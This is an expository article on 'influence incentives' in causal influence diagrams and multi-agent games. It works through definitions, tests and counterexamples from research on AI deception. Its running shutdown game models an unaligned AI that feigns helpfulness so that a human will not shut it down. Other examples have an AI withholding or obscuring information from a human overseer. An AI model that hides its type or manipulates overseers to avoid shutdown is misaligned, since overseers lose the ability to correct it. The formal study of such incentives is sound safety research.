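# Influence incentives in causal models of games: definition, tests and relation to intent

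## Influence diagrams, policies and best responses

Roughly, an agent in a game at equilibrium has an incentive to influence a variable if that variable would have taken a different value had the agent played some worse policy and the other players adjusted to it. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022) set out the formal definition in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* and used it to explain when one agent signals to another or deceives it.

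The concept belongs to a small literature that studies incentives with causal graphs. It is appealing because an observer can predict an agent's behaviour, at least imperfectly, without knowing how the agent works inside, by assuming only that it is smart enough to do what serves its goals. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, give the example of a chess player, human or machine, who has an incentive to capture the opponent's queen. They also point out that a safe altitude for a helicopter is not a safe altitude for an aeroplane, so a claim about incentives is only precise relative to an environment with a particular causal structure. Influence diagrams represent that structure.

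### Where the idea came from

Influence diagrams come from decision analysis, a field that aims to help people make better decisions. Decision analysts already had two measures that resemble incentives. The value of information is the expected utility a decision-maker would gain by observing a variable before choosing, and the value of control is the expected utility gained by setting the variable directly. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024), an Oxford thesis, illustrates both with a player who earns one point for correctly guessing how a fair coin landed. A blind guess earns 0.5 on average, while a player who sees the coin first, or who can place it heads up, earns 1, so both values are 0.5.

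Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) applied these measures to artificial agents in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*. They say an agent has an "observation incentive" for a variable with positive value of information and an "intervention incentive" for a variable with positive value of control. They showed which graphs allow each incentive when one agent makes one decision, and announced a second part on several decisions and several agents.

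Carey and Langlois, writing with Everitt and Shane Legg, then objected that this scheme counts outcomes the agent cannot bring about. For example, a chess program would always have an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation. They instead proposed a "control incentive" on a variable, which requires that the agent's decision can affect its utility through that variable. Carey's thesis uses the later name, "instrumental control incentive".

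In 2021 the work moved towards games. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2021) developed the multi-player version of the diagrams in *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, partly to extend incentive analysis to many agents. That July, Ward (2021) used control incentives in such diagrams to define manipulation in a talk, *Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*. The 2022 paper built on influence incentives and credited the notion to Ryan Carey, citing a 2021 work, "Causal models of incentives". The citation gives no journal or conference, which suggests an unpublished manuscript, so the 2022 paper is the source to use for the wording of the definition. Carey's thesis contains a related notion for a single agent, the impact incentive, which compares a variable under optimal and baseline policies.

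### Nodes, arrows and models

A causal influence diagram is a directed acyclic graph, meaning a set of nodes joined by arrows in which no route along the arrows leads back to its start. Each node stands for a variable, and there are three kinds:

- Chance nodes are things that no player chooses, such as the weather or a worker's temperament.
- Decision nodes are the choices.
- Utility nodes are the payoffs, and their values are numbers. By the usual convention no arrow leaves a utility node.

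An arrow into a chance or utility node is a causal arrow, which means that the variable at its tail affects the variable at its head. An arrow into a decision node, often dotted, is an information arrow, which means that the agent sees the value of the variable at its tail before choosing.

Missing arrows matter as much as the arrows present. In Hammond and colleagues' example of a hiring game, a worker is naturally hard-working or lazy, knows which, and decides whether to go to university. A hiring algorithm observes whether the worker went to university but not the worker's temperament, so no arrow runs from temperament to the hiring decision. There is also no arrow from the university decision to the company's utility, which depends directly only on the worker's temperament and whether the company hired them. Going to university can therefore affect the company's utility only by changing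 the algorithm's decision.

A diagram gives only the structure, while a model adds the range of values each variable can take and a probability distribution for every chance and utility node, given the values of its parents (the nodes with arrows into it). Carey's thesis gives a simple example in which a sprinkler affects a lawn, which in turn affects a gardener's utility. The decision is whether to turn the sprinkler on, and the utility is 1 if the grass is healthy and 0 if not. The grass is healthy 90% of the time when the sprinkler is on, so turning it on has an expected utility of 0.9.

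Older influence diagrams represented only the causal effects of decisions. In a *causal* influence diagram, every arrow between non-decision variables is causal too, so the model also specifies what would happen if an outside intervention changed one of those variables, such as the grass.

Daphne Koller and Brian Milch introduced the multi-agent influence diagram, which extends influence diagrams to games. The only addition to the graph is that each decision node and each utility node belongs to a particular player, while chance nodes belong to no one. A multi-agent influence model adds the ranges and probabilities as before, with each utility a deterministic function of its parents. The decision nodes have no probabilities until the players supply them.

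### Policies and equilibrium

Each player chooses a policy, which gives a probability for every available action at each of the player's decisions, for each combination of values the player might observe there. A pure policy assigns probability 1 to a single action in each situation, while a mixed policy randomises in at least one situation. A policy profile, π, consists of one policy for every player.

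Once a profile is in place, every node in the model has a probability distribution given its parents. Together these determine the probability of every possible course of the game, and so each player's expected utility. For a player i with one utility node U_i, that is

EU_i(π) = Σ u · Pr_π(U_i = u),

where the sum runs over the possible payoffs u. A player with several utility nodes adds up the results.

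Write π_i for player i's policy and π_−i for everybody else's. Then π_i is a best response to π_−i if

EU_i(π_i, π_−i) ≥ EU_i(π′_i, π_−i) for every policy π′_i open to player i.

The inequality is weak, so a player can have many tied best responses to the same opponents. A non-best response does strictly worse than these, so any policy that ties with a best response is also a best response, however different the two policies look in practice.

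A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which every player's policy is a best response to the others', so no player can gain by changing only their own policy. An equilibrium may lead to a bad outcome, and a game may have more than one. Ward and colleagues study games in which some players lack information, and they acknowledge that such games often have many equilibria. Hammond and colleagues define stricter solution concepts that exclude some of these equilibria, such as those that rely on threats a player would have no reason to carry out.

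### The shutdown game

The running example in Ward and colleagues' paper is a game between an AI, S, and a human, T, which they adapted from a signalling game by Cho and Kreps. It has one chance node, V, the AI's type. The AI is aligned with the human's preferences (V = 1) or unaligned (V = −1), with equal probability. S observes its type and then chooses D_S: help humans (1) or not (−1). T sees that action but not the type, and chooses D_T: leave S on (1) or shut it down (−1). The utilities are

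U_S = V·D_S + 10·D_T and U_T = V·D_T.

Multiplying these out gives eight possible outcomes, with S's payoff first in each cell.

| Type and action of S | T leaves S on | T shuts S down |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned, helps | 11, 1 | −9, −1 |
| Aligned, does not help | 9, 1 | −11, −1 |
| Unaligned, helps | 9, −1 | −11, 1 |
| Unaligned, does not help | 11, −1 | −9, 1 |

An aligned S likes helping and an unaligned S dislikes it, but this preference is worth only 2 points, while staying on is worth 20. T's payoff depends only on whether the decision fits the type, so S's action has no direct effect on it.

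Suppose first that S naively follows its type, so that D_S = V. T can then infer S's type from its action, and T's best response is to copy that action, leaving S on if S helps and shutting it down if S does not. T earns 1 every time.

Against a T that copies, however, the naive policy is a poor one for S. With D_T equal to D_S, S's payoff becomes (V + 10)·D_S. The bracket is 11 for an aligned S and 9 for an unaligned S. Both are positive, so either type does best by helping. Averaged over the two types, S's four pure policies earn the following:

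- always help: 10
- follow the type: 1
- do the opposite of the type: −1
- never help: −10

Mixed policies fall in between, so always helping is S's only best response to copying.

If S always helps, T learns nothing about S's type from the action and still thinks the two types equally likely. Leaving S on earns T 1 half the time and −1 the other half, an average of 0, and shutting S down also averages 0. Copying is therefore a best response for T, and the two policies together are a Nash equilibrium, as Ward and colleagues state. S's expected utility is 10, the mean of 11 and 9, and T's is 0.

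In this equilibrium, however, T's policy only ties for best. Every policy T could adopt earns 0 against an S that always helps, including leaving S on whatever it does. But if T always left S on, there would be no equilibrium with an S that always helps, because an unaligned S would get 11 instead of 9 by not helping. The unaligned S keeps helping because of how T would react if it refused, which never happens in this equilibrium.

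The game has other equilibria. In one that mirrors the first, S never helps and T shuts S down only if it *does* help. S's payoff is now (V − 10)·D_S, and V − 10 is negative for both types, so refusing to help is best for both. S again expects 10 and T again expects 0. The human's behaviour is odd, but Nash equilibrium does not exclude it. Any statement about incentives "at equilibrium" in this game therefore has to specify which equilibrium is meant.

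### Exogenous variables and interventions

Saying that a variable *would have been different* under another policy means comparing two courses of events, which can differ by chance alone. For example, suppose the shutdown game also included a fair coin toss that no player could affect. If the coin were tossed independently under each of two policy profiles, the results would differ half the time, even though no player had influenced them.

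Structural causal models solve this by moving all the randomness into background variables, called exogenous variables. In Carey and colleagues' definition, each ordinary variable has its own exogenous variable and a deterministic function that computes its value from its parents and that exogenous variable. The model also specifies a probability distribution under which the exogenous variables are independent of one another. A *setting* ε assigns a value to every exogenous variable and so determines the value of every ordinary variable. W(ε) denotes the value of a variable W in that setting.

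An intervention, do(X = x), replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves the other functions unchanged. W_x is the value W would take under that intervention. In Carey and colleagues' example, putting a lecture online affects attendance, and attendance affects test results. If A is attendance and l stands for putting the lecture online, A_l is the attendance that would follow. The notation can also be nested. If R is the test results, R_{A_l} is what they would be if attendance changed to its level under an online lecture but the lecture itself stayed as it was. Instrumental control incentives depend on nested values like this because they concern an effect that runs through only one variable.

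Ordinary probabilities are not enough to answer these questions, as Carey's sprinkler example shows with slightly altered numbers. Suppose grass is healthy 90% of the time with the sprinkler on and 10% of the time with it off. It could be that nine lawns in ten need water and the tenth is healthy only if left dry, or that eight in ten need water, one is healthy regardless and one is never healthy. Both accounts fit the percentages, but they differ on whether a lawn that is healthy with the sprinkler on would also have been healthy with it off. On the first account it certainly would not, while on the second there is a one in nine chance that it would.

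The same construction works for games. *Discovering Agents* (2022) starts from the functions for the non-decision variables and adds each player's policy as the function for its decisions, which turns the game into a structural causal model. Each decision has its own exogenous variable, which can supply the player's private randomness if the policy is mixed. In a structural causal game, a setting and a policy profile together determine the value of every variable (*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, 2023).

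Ward and colleagues state their 2022 definition in multi-agent influence models, which need not have exogenous variables. They treat two variables as equal only if they differ with probability zero. They concede in a footnote that this is stronger than they need, since two variables may differ by chance alone, and they refer to structural causal games for a solution.

The remedy is easy to apply in the shutdown game because, with pure policies, only S's type is random, which leaves two settings to compare.

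| Setting | S always helps, T copies | S follows its type, T copies |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | S helps and stays on (11, 1) | S helps and stays on (11, 1) |
| Unaligned | S helps and stays on (9, −1) | S refuses and T shuts it down (−9, 1) |
| Average payoffs | 10, 0 | 1, 1 |

The change of policy reverses T's decision if S is unaligned and makes no difference if S is aligned. In the unaligned case, the intervention do(D_S = −1), with T still copying, also changes D_T from 1 to −1. The two operations are not the same in general, because intervening on S's action leaves T's policy unchanged, whereas changing S's policy can give T reason to adopt a new one. They agree here because T's best response to the naive policy is still to copy.

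## The definition, clause by clause

Definition 4 of the 2022 paper states the influence incentive exactly. Write W for the variable of interest, since V already stands for the AI's type in the shutdown game. At a Nash equilibrium π = (π_i, π_−i), player i has an incentive to influence W if there is a non-best response σ_i to π_−i such that

W(π) ≠ W(σ_i, σ_−i) for every best response σ_−i of the other players to σ_i.

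Each pair (σ_i, σ_−i) is a comparison profile. The incentive exists if there is a policy σ_i that does worse than π_i against the others' equilibrium policies, and W differs from its equilibrium value in every comparison profile where the others best respond to σ_i. Such a policy is a *witness* for the incentive, the logician's term for an example that makes a "there is" claim true. W can be any variable in the model, including another player's decision, a chance event or a payoff.

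The formula is more exact than the sentences that introduce it. Ward and colleagues say that W would have been different if the agent had not played a best response, which leaves open how the other players would react. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, 2022) adds that this must hold "no matter how the other players optimally responded", which matches the word "every" in the formula. The formula requires only one worse policy to change W, but both wordings could also be read as requiring all worse policies to change it.

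### The verdict in the shutdown game

Let W be T's decision. In the equilibrium where S always helps and T copies S's action, T leaves S on with probability 1.

Now suppose S helps only when it is aligned. If T copies, this policy gives S a utility of 1 instead of 10, so it is not a best response. T's only best response to it is still to copy, so there is only one comparison profile. In that profile, T leaves S on exactly when S is aligned, and the probability that S is left on falls from 1 to 1/2. S therefore has an incentive to influence T's decision.

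Both workshop versions of the paper reach this conclusion, but Ward and colleagues twice name the wrong type. They write that in the comparison profile T leaves S on whenever S is *unaligned*, which should read "aligned", and later that a human who could see the type would shut S down whenever it is *aligned*, which should read "unaligned". The equation next to the second error, D_T = V, is correct, and so is a later passage on the same point. Neither error affects the results.

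S has three pure policies that are worse than always helping, and they don't all serve as witnesses.

| S's policy | S's utility if T copies | T's best responses | When T leaves S on | Witness? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help only if aligned | 1 | Copy S's action | Only if S is aligned | Yes |
| Help only if unaligned | −1 | Do the reverse of S's action | Only if S is aligned | Yes |
| Never help | −10 | Any policy | Depends on which T picks | No |

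The first two policies each reveal S's type, so they lead to the same decisions even though help means opposite things in the two cases. The third policy reveals nothing about S's type, so T earns 0 on average whatever it does. Leaving S on is therefore among T's best responses, and in that comparison profile T's decision is the same as at equilibrium.

The last row also shows why it matters that the definition requires only one witness. If *every* non-best response had to change W, "never help" would be a counterexample, and S would have no incentive to influence T's decision.

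### One equilibrium at a time

The definition applies to a particular equilibrium, and it can be met in one equilibrium of a game but not in another. Suppose two friends each choose between a north café and a south café without knowing the other's choice. Each gets 1 if they meet and 0 if they don't. The game has three equilibria: both go north, both go south, or each tosses a fair coin.

When both go north, going south is a non-best response for the first friend, since it earns 0 instead of 1. The second friend's only best response to it is to go south too, so the first friend has an incentive to influence the second friend's choice. If both toss coins instead, the graph and payoffs stay the same, but either café gives the first friend a 1/2 chance of meeting the second, and so does any mixture of the two. The first friend then has no non-best response, so has no incentive to influence anything.

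In the shutdown game the verdict is more stable, but the witness can change. In another equilibrium, S always helps, and T leaves it on only a tenth of the time after help and never after a refusal. An unaligned S then expects −9 whether it helps or refuses, so helping only when aligned is also a best response and no longer qualifies as a witness. Helping only when unaligned still qualifies, because S expects −10 from it instead of −8, and T's best response to it leaves S on half the time instead of a tenth.

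Someone who doesn't know which equilibrium the players will reach has to say whether a claim about an influence incentive applies to some equilibrium or to all of them. In *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) answer a causal question about a game with a set containing one value for each equilibrium, then ask whether a statement holds for every member of the set or for at least one. The same could be done with influence incentives, although a claim about every equilibrium is trivially true if the game has none.

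### Some non-best response

The requirement that σ_i be a non-best response excludes ties. Suppose a man chooses between a red shirt and a blue one, and the colour doesn't affect his payoff. If he wears red, choosing blue instead would have changed the colour. But blue is also a best response, so this comparison doesn't count, and he has no incentive to influence the colour, which seems right.

The exclusion is easy to get around, because a policy covers all of a player's choices at once. Suppose the man also decides whether to go to work, and gets paid only if he goes. At equilibrium he wears red and goes to work. "Wear blue and stay at home" is a non-best response, because he loses his pay by staying at home. It also makes the shirt blue, so under the definition he has an incentive to influence the colour of his shirt, even though he doesn't care about it. The loss comes from one part of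 the policy and the change in W from another, and the definition doesn't require them to be connected.

One possible repair is to also require that W be the same under all of the player's best responses to π_−i. Wearing red to work and wearing blue to work are both best responses, so the shirt example would fail this condition. Always helping is S's only best response to copying, so the verdict in the shutdown game would not change.

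The same clause can leave out influence that looks important. At the shutdown game's equilibrium, all of T's policies give T the same expected utility, so T has no non-best response and therefore no incentive to influence S's action under the definition. Yet an unaligned S keeps helping only because T's policy is to copy.

The definition doesn't depend on how much worse σ_i is or how much W changes. Suppose an aligned S always helps and an unaligned S helps 99% of the time. Against a T that copies, S's expected utility is 9.91 instead of 10. T's only best response is still to copy, because help is slightly more likely to come from an aligned S than an unaligned one, and a refusal can only come from an unaligned one. T therefore shuts S down in 0.5% of games, which is enough for an influence incentive. The definition determines only whether an incentive exists, so its strength has to be measured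 some other way.

### Every best response of the others

The definition uses two sets of policies for the other players. Whether σ_i is a non-best response is judged against their *old* policies, π_−i, while the value of W in the comparison depends on their *new* ones, σ_−i.

The hiring game shows how much the two can differ. In Hammond and colleagues' version, a worker gains 5 from a job offer and loses 1 by going to university if hard-working, or 2 if lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard-working worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard-working one. The worker is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy. In one equilibrium, the worker always goes to university and the firm hires only graduates, so the worker always gets the job and has an expected payoff of 3.5.

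Suppose a lottery decided with equal chances whether the worker went to university. If the firm still hired only graduates, the worker would get the job half the time and expect 1.75, which makes the lottery a non-best response. But if the firm knew about the lottery, it would see that a degree reveals nothing about temperament. Hiring everyone then earns it 0.5 on average, while rejecting everyone loses 0.5. So it would hire everyone, and the worker would always get the job, just as at equilibrium. The lottery changes the hiring decision if the firm's policy stays fixed and leaves it unchanged if the firm adapts. Only the second comparison counts for Definition 4, so the lottery is not a witness. (Going to university only if hard-working is one, because the firm would then rightly reject non-graduates.)

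Hammond and colleagues distinguish the two comparisons by what the players know. A *post-policy* intervention changes something after the players have chosen their policies, when they can no longer react. In a *pre-policy* intervention, they learn of the change before choosing and can take it into account. Definition 4 uses a pre-policy intervention that gives player i a new policy. Once the firm has adapted, the worker expects 4.25 from the lottery, which is more than at equilibrium, so a policy that is not a best response need not leave the player worse off in the comparison profile.

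The word "every" matters when the other players are indifferent. Suppose S can whistle, which lowers its utility by 1, before T takes one of two equally comfortable seats. T hears whether S whistled but doesn't care. In one equilibrium, S stays silent and T takes the left seat whatever it hears. Whistling is then a non-best response, since it lowers S's utility without changing T's seat. T's best responses to whistling include both switching to the right seat after a whistle and taking the left seat as before. Because T may act as before, whistling fails the "every" clause, and S has no incentive to influence T's seat.

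If the definition required a change under only *some* best response, S would have this incentive simply because T might happen to do something else. An indifferent player could then seem to be influenced by anyone who had a bad option. "Never help" fails in the shutdown game for the same reason.

A drawback of the clause is that it takes no account of how likely each best response is. Even if T has a strong habit of changing seats when somebody whistles, and S knows this, a single best response in which T stays put rules whistling out. A modeller who wants habits to count has to build them into T's payoffs or restrict the best responses T can choose from.

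### What "different" means

The symbol ≠ in the definition is ambiguous. Ward and colleagues write W(π) for the probability distribution of W under the profile π, which suggests that W differs between two profiles if its distribution differs. But they treat two variables as equal if they differ with probability zero. This test, called almost-sure equality, compares the variables' values, not their distributions.

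Almost-sure equality makes sense for two variables in the same course of play. For example, if S follows its type and T copies S, then T's decision equals S's type with probability 1. But the definition needs to compare one variable under two different profiles, which never occur together. To say how often its values differ, we first have to specify which course of play under π corresponds to which under the comparison profile.

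Distributions avoid this problem. Suppose a machine tosses a hidden fair coin and shows heads or tails on a display. An agent who cannot see the coin sets a switch that makes the display either copy the coin or reverse it. The agent gets 1 if the display matches the coin and 0 otherwise, so it chooses "copy". If it had chosen "reverse", the display would have shown the opposite side on every toss.

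The display shows heads half the time under either setting, and also if the agent chooses the setting at random, so no policy changes the display's distribution. If we compare distributions, we therefore find no incentive for the agent to influence the display, even though the agent's payoff depends only on whether the display matches the coin.

This failure needs a fairly special set-up. If the agent could see the coin and choose directly what to display, "always show heads" would be a non-best response with a different distribution, so it would serve as a witness. A test that compares distributions can therefore miss the switch from copying to reversing but still give the right result because of another policy.

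Requiring almost-sure equality with fresh randomness has the opposite problem, because it finds influence where there is none. If chance events occurred independently under the two profiles, S's type in the shutdown game would differ between the equilibrium and the comparison half the time. Since S has non-best responses available, it would then have an incentive to influence its own type, even though chance settles that type before S acts. The same would be true of any fair coin that nobody influences. A variable would count as unchanged only if it took the same fixed value with certainty under both profiles.

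The definition avoids both errors by comparing W under the two profiles at the same setting ε of the exogenous variables. W counts as different if its two values differ in settings that have positive total probability. S's policy doesn't change S's type in any setting, but moving the switch from "copy" to "reverse" flips the side the display shows in every setting.

| Variable and change of policy | Compare distributions | Compare values, fresh randomness | Compare values, shared randomness |
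|---|---|---|---|
| A coin nobody touches, any change | Same | Different | Same |
| The display, from copying to reversing | Same | Different | Different |
| T's decision, when S starts to follow its type | Different | Different | Different |

Only shared randomness gives the answer we would want in all three rows. The three readings are also ordered. If the distributions differ, the values must sometimes differ, however we pair up the two courses of events. A difference in distributions is therefore enough for a positive verdict, which is why the probabilities 1 and 1/2 decide the verdict in the shutdown game without any exogenous variables. If the distributions match, we have to look at the settings of the exogenous variables.

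Ward and colleagues use both readings in their examples. In the shutdown game, they compare probabilities. In SmartVault, another of their games, an AI could tell a human whether a diamond is in a vault, but it is rewarded for a prediction the human cannot understand. The human has to guess between two equally likely possibilities. Ward and colleagues say that the AI has an incentive to influence the guess at every equilibrium, because a plain report would make the guess correct. At one of these equilibria, the human guesses by tossing a fair coin. A report would make the guess always match the vault, but the human would still guess "diamond" half the time, so the distribution of guesses wouldn't change. The argument therefore works at that equilibrium only if one compares values.

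#### When the players themselves randomise

Shared randomness solves both coin problems when the randomness comes from chance nodes and the policies are pure. If the policies are mixed, we must also decide what happens to a player's own coin tosses when the situation changes.

Suppose that at equilibrium in the whistling game, T tosses a fair coin to choose its seat, whether or not it hears a whistle. The definition then gives S an incentive to influence T's seat by whistling, although it would be natural to say that S still has none, since T could do the same after S whistles. The incentive arises because Hammond and colleagues assume that a player's randomness is independent across policies and across the situations a player may observe. The toss T makes after a whistle is therefore separate from the one it makes after silence, and the two results differ half the time. This is true whatever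 T does after a whistle, since nothing it chooses there can depend on the toss it would have made after silence. T's seat therefore counts as "different" in every comparison profile.

If T instead tossed one coin in advance and used the result in both situations, one of its best responses would leave its seat unchanged in every setting. The "every" clause would then rule whistling out again. The two accounts give the same value for every probability an observer could measure. Hammond and colleagues point out that a mixed policy can typically be represented as a deterministic rule with an exogenous variable in infinitely many ways, and that the choice may affect the answers to counterfactual questions. They assume independence when nothing else is known about how the players randomise. For influence incentives, the single coin seems the better choice in this example, because independence brings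 back the problem with the untouched coin.

### Three or more players

With two players, "the others' best responses to σ_i" is clear, because the one other player has a finite number of pure policies and at least one of them does best. With three or more players, the phrase is ambiguous. Ward and colleagues define a best response for one player, given a policy for everybody else, but in Definition 4 the phrase covers several players at once and only player i's policy is given.

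Suppose player 1 chooses left or right and gets paid for choosing left. Player 2 gets paid for matching player 1, and player 3 for matching player 2. None of them sees the others' choices, and at equilibrium they all choose left. Does player 1 have an incentive to influence player 3's choice?

If player 1 went right, player 2 would do best to go right as well. What player 3 should do depends on what one assumes about player 2:

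- If each of the others responds separately, with everyone except player 1 held at their equilibrium policies, player 3 faces a player 2 who still goes left. Player 3 stays left, and player 1 has no incentive to influence player 3's choice.
- If the others must also respond to each other, player 3 faces a player 2 who has gone right. Player 3 goes right too, and player 1 has the incentive.

The second reading seems better. Under the first, the comparison profile has player 2 going right and player 3 going left, and player 3 would want to change once it knew this. The second also matches how Hammond and colleagues treat a pre-policy intervention on one player's policy. They fix that policy and let the remaining players reach an equilibrium among themselves. On the second reading, a comparison profile is any profile in which player 1 plays σ_1 and every other player best responds to everyone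 else.

If the remaining players have several equilibria, "every" covers all of them. Suppose players 2 and 3 got paid only for matching each other. If player 1 went right, they could both go right or both stay left. Player 1 would have no incentive to influence either of them, which makes sense because they don't care what player 1 does.

They may also have no equilibrium. Hammond and colleagues show that this can happen in games where players randomise separately at each decision and may forget what they knew or did earlier. Definition 4 would then wrongly imply that player i has an incentive to influence every variable in the model, including a coin that nobody touches, because a statement about every comparison profile is automatically true if there are none. Adding the condition that at least one comparison profile exists would prevent this. The condition makes no difference when no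 player ever forgets, since Hammond and colleagues also show that an equilibrium must then exist. This includes every game in which each player decides only once.

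## Checking a model for an influence incentive

Checking for an influence incentive means working out equilibria and best responses, which takes a full model with numbers in it. The steps follow the clauses of Definition 4:

1. Draw the influence diagram, including what each player observes.
2. Fix the probabilities of the chance nodes and the payoffs.
3. Find a Nash equilibrium and note how the variable behaves there.
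4. Choose a policy that earns the agent less than its equilibrium policy does against the others' equilibrium policies.
5. Hold that policy fixed and find all the ways the other players can best respond to it.
6. Compare the variable in each resulting profile with the variable at equilibrium.

If the variable differs in every profile, the agent has the incentive. If it stays the same in any profile, the policy from step 4 is not a witness, and the analyst has to try another.

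Step 5 is fairly simple because a player with a fixed policy no longer has a choice to make. Hammond and colleagues (2021) turn such a player's decision node into a chance node whose probabilities come from the policy. The remaining players then face a smaller game in which the agent is part of the environment.

### Proving that there is no incentive

One witness proves that an incentive exists, but proving that none exists requires ruling out every worse policy. There are usually infinitely many of these because players can mix their actions in any proportion.

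Testing only the pure policies is not enough. Suppose a parent hides a present in the hall cupboard, the hall chest or the kitchen. The cupboard and the kitchen are equally convenient and earn the parent 1, while the chest is awkward and earns 0. A child then searches the hall or the kitchen, and gets 1 for choosing the right room. In one equilibrium, the parent uses the cupboard and the child searches the hall.

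The chest is the parent's only pure policy that isn't a best response, and if the parent used it, the child would still search the hall. If the parent used the kitchen, the child would search there instead, but the kitchen ties with the cupboard as a best response, so it doesn't count. Now suppose the parent uses the kitchen nine times in ten and the chest otherwise. The parent then earns 0.9 instead of 1, and the child's only best response is to search the kitchen. This mixed policy is therefore a witness, although no pure policy is.

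In small games one can still cover all the mixed policies by dividing them into groups. In the shutdown game, let *a* be the probability that an aligned S helps and *b* the probability that an unaligned S helps. At the equilibrium where S always helps and T copies, both are 1, and any other pair is a non-best response. There are three cases:

- If *a* > *b*, help is better evidence of an aligned S, so T copies. S stays on with probability (*a* + *b*)/2, which is less than 1.
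- If *a* < *b*, T does the reverse of S's action. S stays on with probability 1 − (*a* + *b*)/2, which is also less than 1.
- If *a* = *b*, S's action carries no information about its type, so leaving S on every time is one of T's best responses.

The witnesses are therefore exactly the policies that make S's action informative.

We can sometimes skip this search by finding a property shared by every best response of the other players. Ward and colleagues do this for a version of the shutdown game in which T observes V, the AI's type. T's payoff is V·D_T, so T does best by setting D_T equal to V, whatever S has done. This holds at every equilibrium and in every comparison profile, for both pure and mixed policies, so S has no incentive to influence T's decision in this version.

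### The revealing/denying game

A third game from Ward and colleagues illustrates the whole procedure. It follows a reasoning pattern that Avi Pfeffer and Ya'akov Gal had described, in which one player controls whether another learns something that the first player may not know.

An AI, S, and a human, T, form part of a nuclear command system. An intelligence report, V, predicts an incoming attack (1) or no attack (−1). S cannot read the report, but it chooses whether to reveal it to T (1) or deny it (0). T receives X = V·D_S, which is the report's content if S reveals it and 0 if S doesn't. T then launches a strike (1) or holds back (−1). The payoffs are

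U_S = −D_T and U_T = V·D_T.

S always wants to avoid a launch, while T wants to launch only if an attack is coming.

Suppose the report predicts an attack with probability 0.7. If S reveals the report, T's best response is to act on it, so T launches 70% of the time. S's expected utility is then 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 1 = −0.4. If S denies T the report, T knows only the 0.7 probability and always launches, which gives S −1. The same calculation with a probability of 0.3 gives the lower half of the table.

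| Chance of attack | S's policy | T's best response | Chance of launch | S expects | T expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Reveal | Act on the report | 0.7 | −0.4 | 1 |
| 0.7 | Deny | Launch | 1 | −1 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | Reveal | Act on the report | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.3 | Deny | Hold back | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

In the equilibria where T would respond sensibly to whatever it received, S reveals at 0.7 and denies at 0.3. At 0.7, denying is a non-best response that would raise the chance of a launch from 0.7 to 1. At 0.3, revealing is a non-best response that would raise that chance from 0 to 0.3. S has an incentive to influence T's decision in both cases, even though it never learns what the report contains.

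### When the answer depends on the equilibrium

If the probability of an attack is exactly 1/2, T is indifferent between launching and holding back when it receives no report. Let *q* be the probability that T launches in that situation. Denying then gives S an expected utility of 1 − 2*q*. If T acts on any report it receives, revealing gives S an expected utility of 0, because T launches half the time. The equilibrium therefore depends on *q*, and so does whether there is an influence incentive.

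| *q* | S at equilibrium | Incentive to influence T's decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | Denies | Yes |
| Exactly 1/2 | Does either, since both earn 0 | No, because S has no non-best response |
| Above 1/2 | Reveals | Yes if one compares values, no if one compares distributions |

The last row, like SmartVault, depends on what "different" means. When S reveals, T launches exactly when an attack is coming. If S denied the report, T could best respond by tossing a fair coin. This would leave the distribution of T's decision unchanged but reverse the decision in half the cases. Ward and colleagues write that S is indifferent at 0.5, which is true only if *q* is exactly 1/2.

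There are further equilibria at the other two probabilities. Ward and colleagues claim that S denies the report at every equilibrium when an attack is less likely than not, but this overlooks what T might do in situations that never arise. Suppose that at 0.3, T would launch if it received no report. Denying would then earn S −1 and revealing would earn 0.4, so S reveals. Because the report always arrives, T never has to carry out its threat, and both players are best-responding. S still has an incentive to influence T's decision, since T's best response to denial would be never to launch.

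In another equilibrium at 0.3, S denies the report and T would hold back no matter what a report predicted. S earns 1 under every policy, so every policy is a best response and S has no influence incentive. In the paper, deception requires an influence incentive, so this equilibrium is also an exception to the paper's claim that S has an incentive to deceive T at every equilibrium in this case.

At 0.7, if T would launch even after a report that no attack was coming, S gets −1 from both actions. It may therefore deny the report, and again it has no influence incentive.

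### What equilibrium refinements can settle

These extra equilibria depend on T planning to act against its own interests in situations it never expects to face. Game theorists exclude such plans with refinements, which are stricter requirements than Nash equilibrium.

Trembling-hand perfection is an equilibrium refinement that allows for mistakes. In a perturbed game, players must take every available action with at least some small probability in each situation. An equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if it is the limit of equilibria of such games as the required probabilities shrink to zero.

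In the revealing/denying game, S's mistakes mean that T sometimes receives a report and sometimes doesn't, so T has to respond sensibly in both cases. At 0.3, T can no longer plan to launch without a report, or to ignore a report of an attack. At 0.7, it can no longer plan to launch after a report that no attack is coming. S then reveals at 0.7 and denies at 0.3, with an influence incentive each time, as Ward and colleagues describe. At 0.5, trembles don't settle T's response to a missing report. S cannot read the report, so its mistakes are unrelated to what the report says. A missing report therefore still leaves T with even odds, and *q* can take any value.

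Another refinement, subgame perfection, requires the players' policies to form an equilibrium in every part of the game that can be solved separately. It can reverse the result of a check for an influence incentive, as in an example that Hammond and colleagues (2023) use for another purpose. A warehouse robot moves quickly or slowly, and a second robot sees this and decides whether to patrol. Quick movement sometimes breaks things. The second robot can repair them on patrol, but it can also obstruct the first robot.

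The first robot's expected payoff is 2 if it moves quickly and the second robot patrols. If it moves slowly, its expected payoff is 1 if the second robot patrols and 2 if the second robot doesn't. The second robot does better by patrolling after a quick move and by not patrolling after a slow one.

In one Nash equilibrium, the first robot moves quickly and the second patrols regardless of what it sees. Moving slowly is then not a best response for the first robot, and if it did move slowly, the second robot's best response would be to not patrol. The first robot therefore has an incentive to influence the patrol.

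This equilibrium is not subgame perfect, because patrolling after a slow move would earn the second robot 5 instead of 6. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, the second robot patrols only after a quick move. The first robot then earns 2 either way, so every response is a best response and it has no influence incentive. This result is strange because the first robot's movement now determines whether the second robot patrols.

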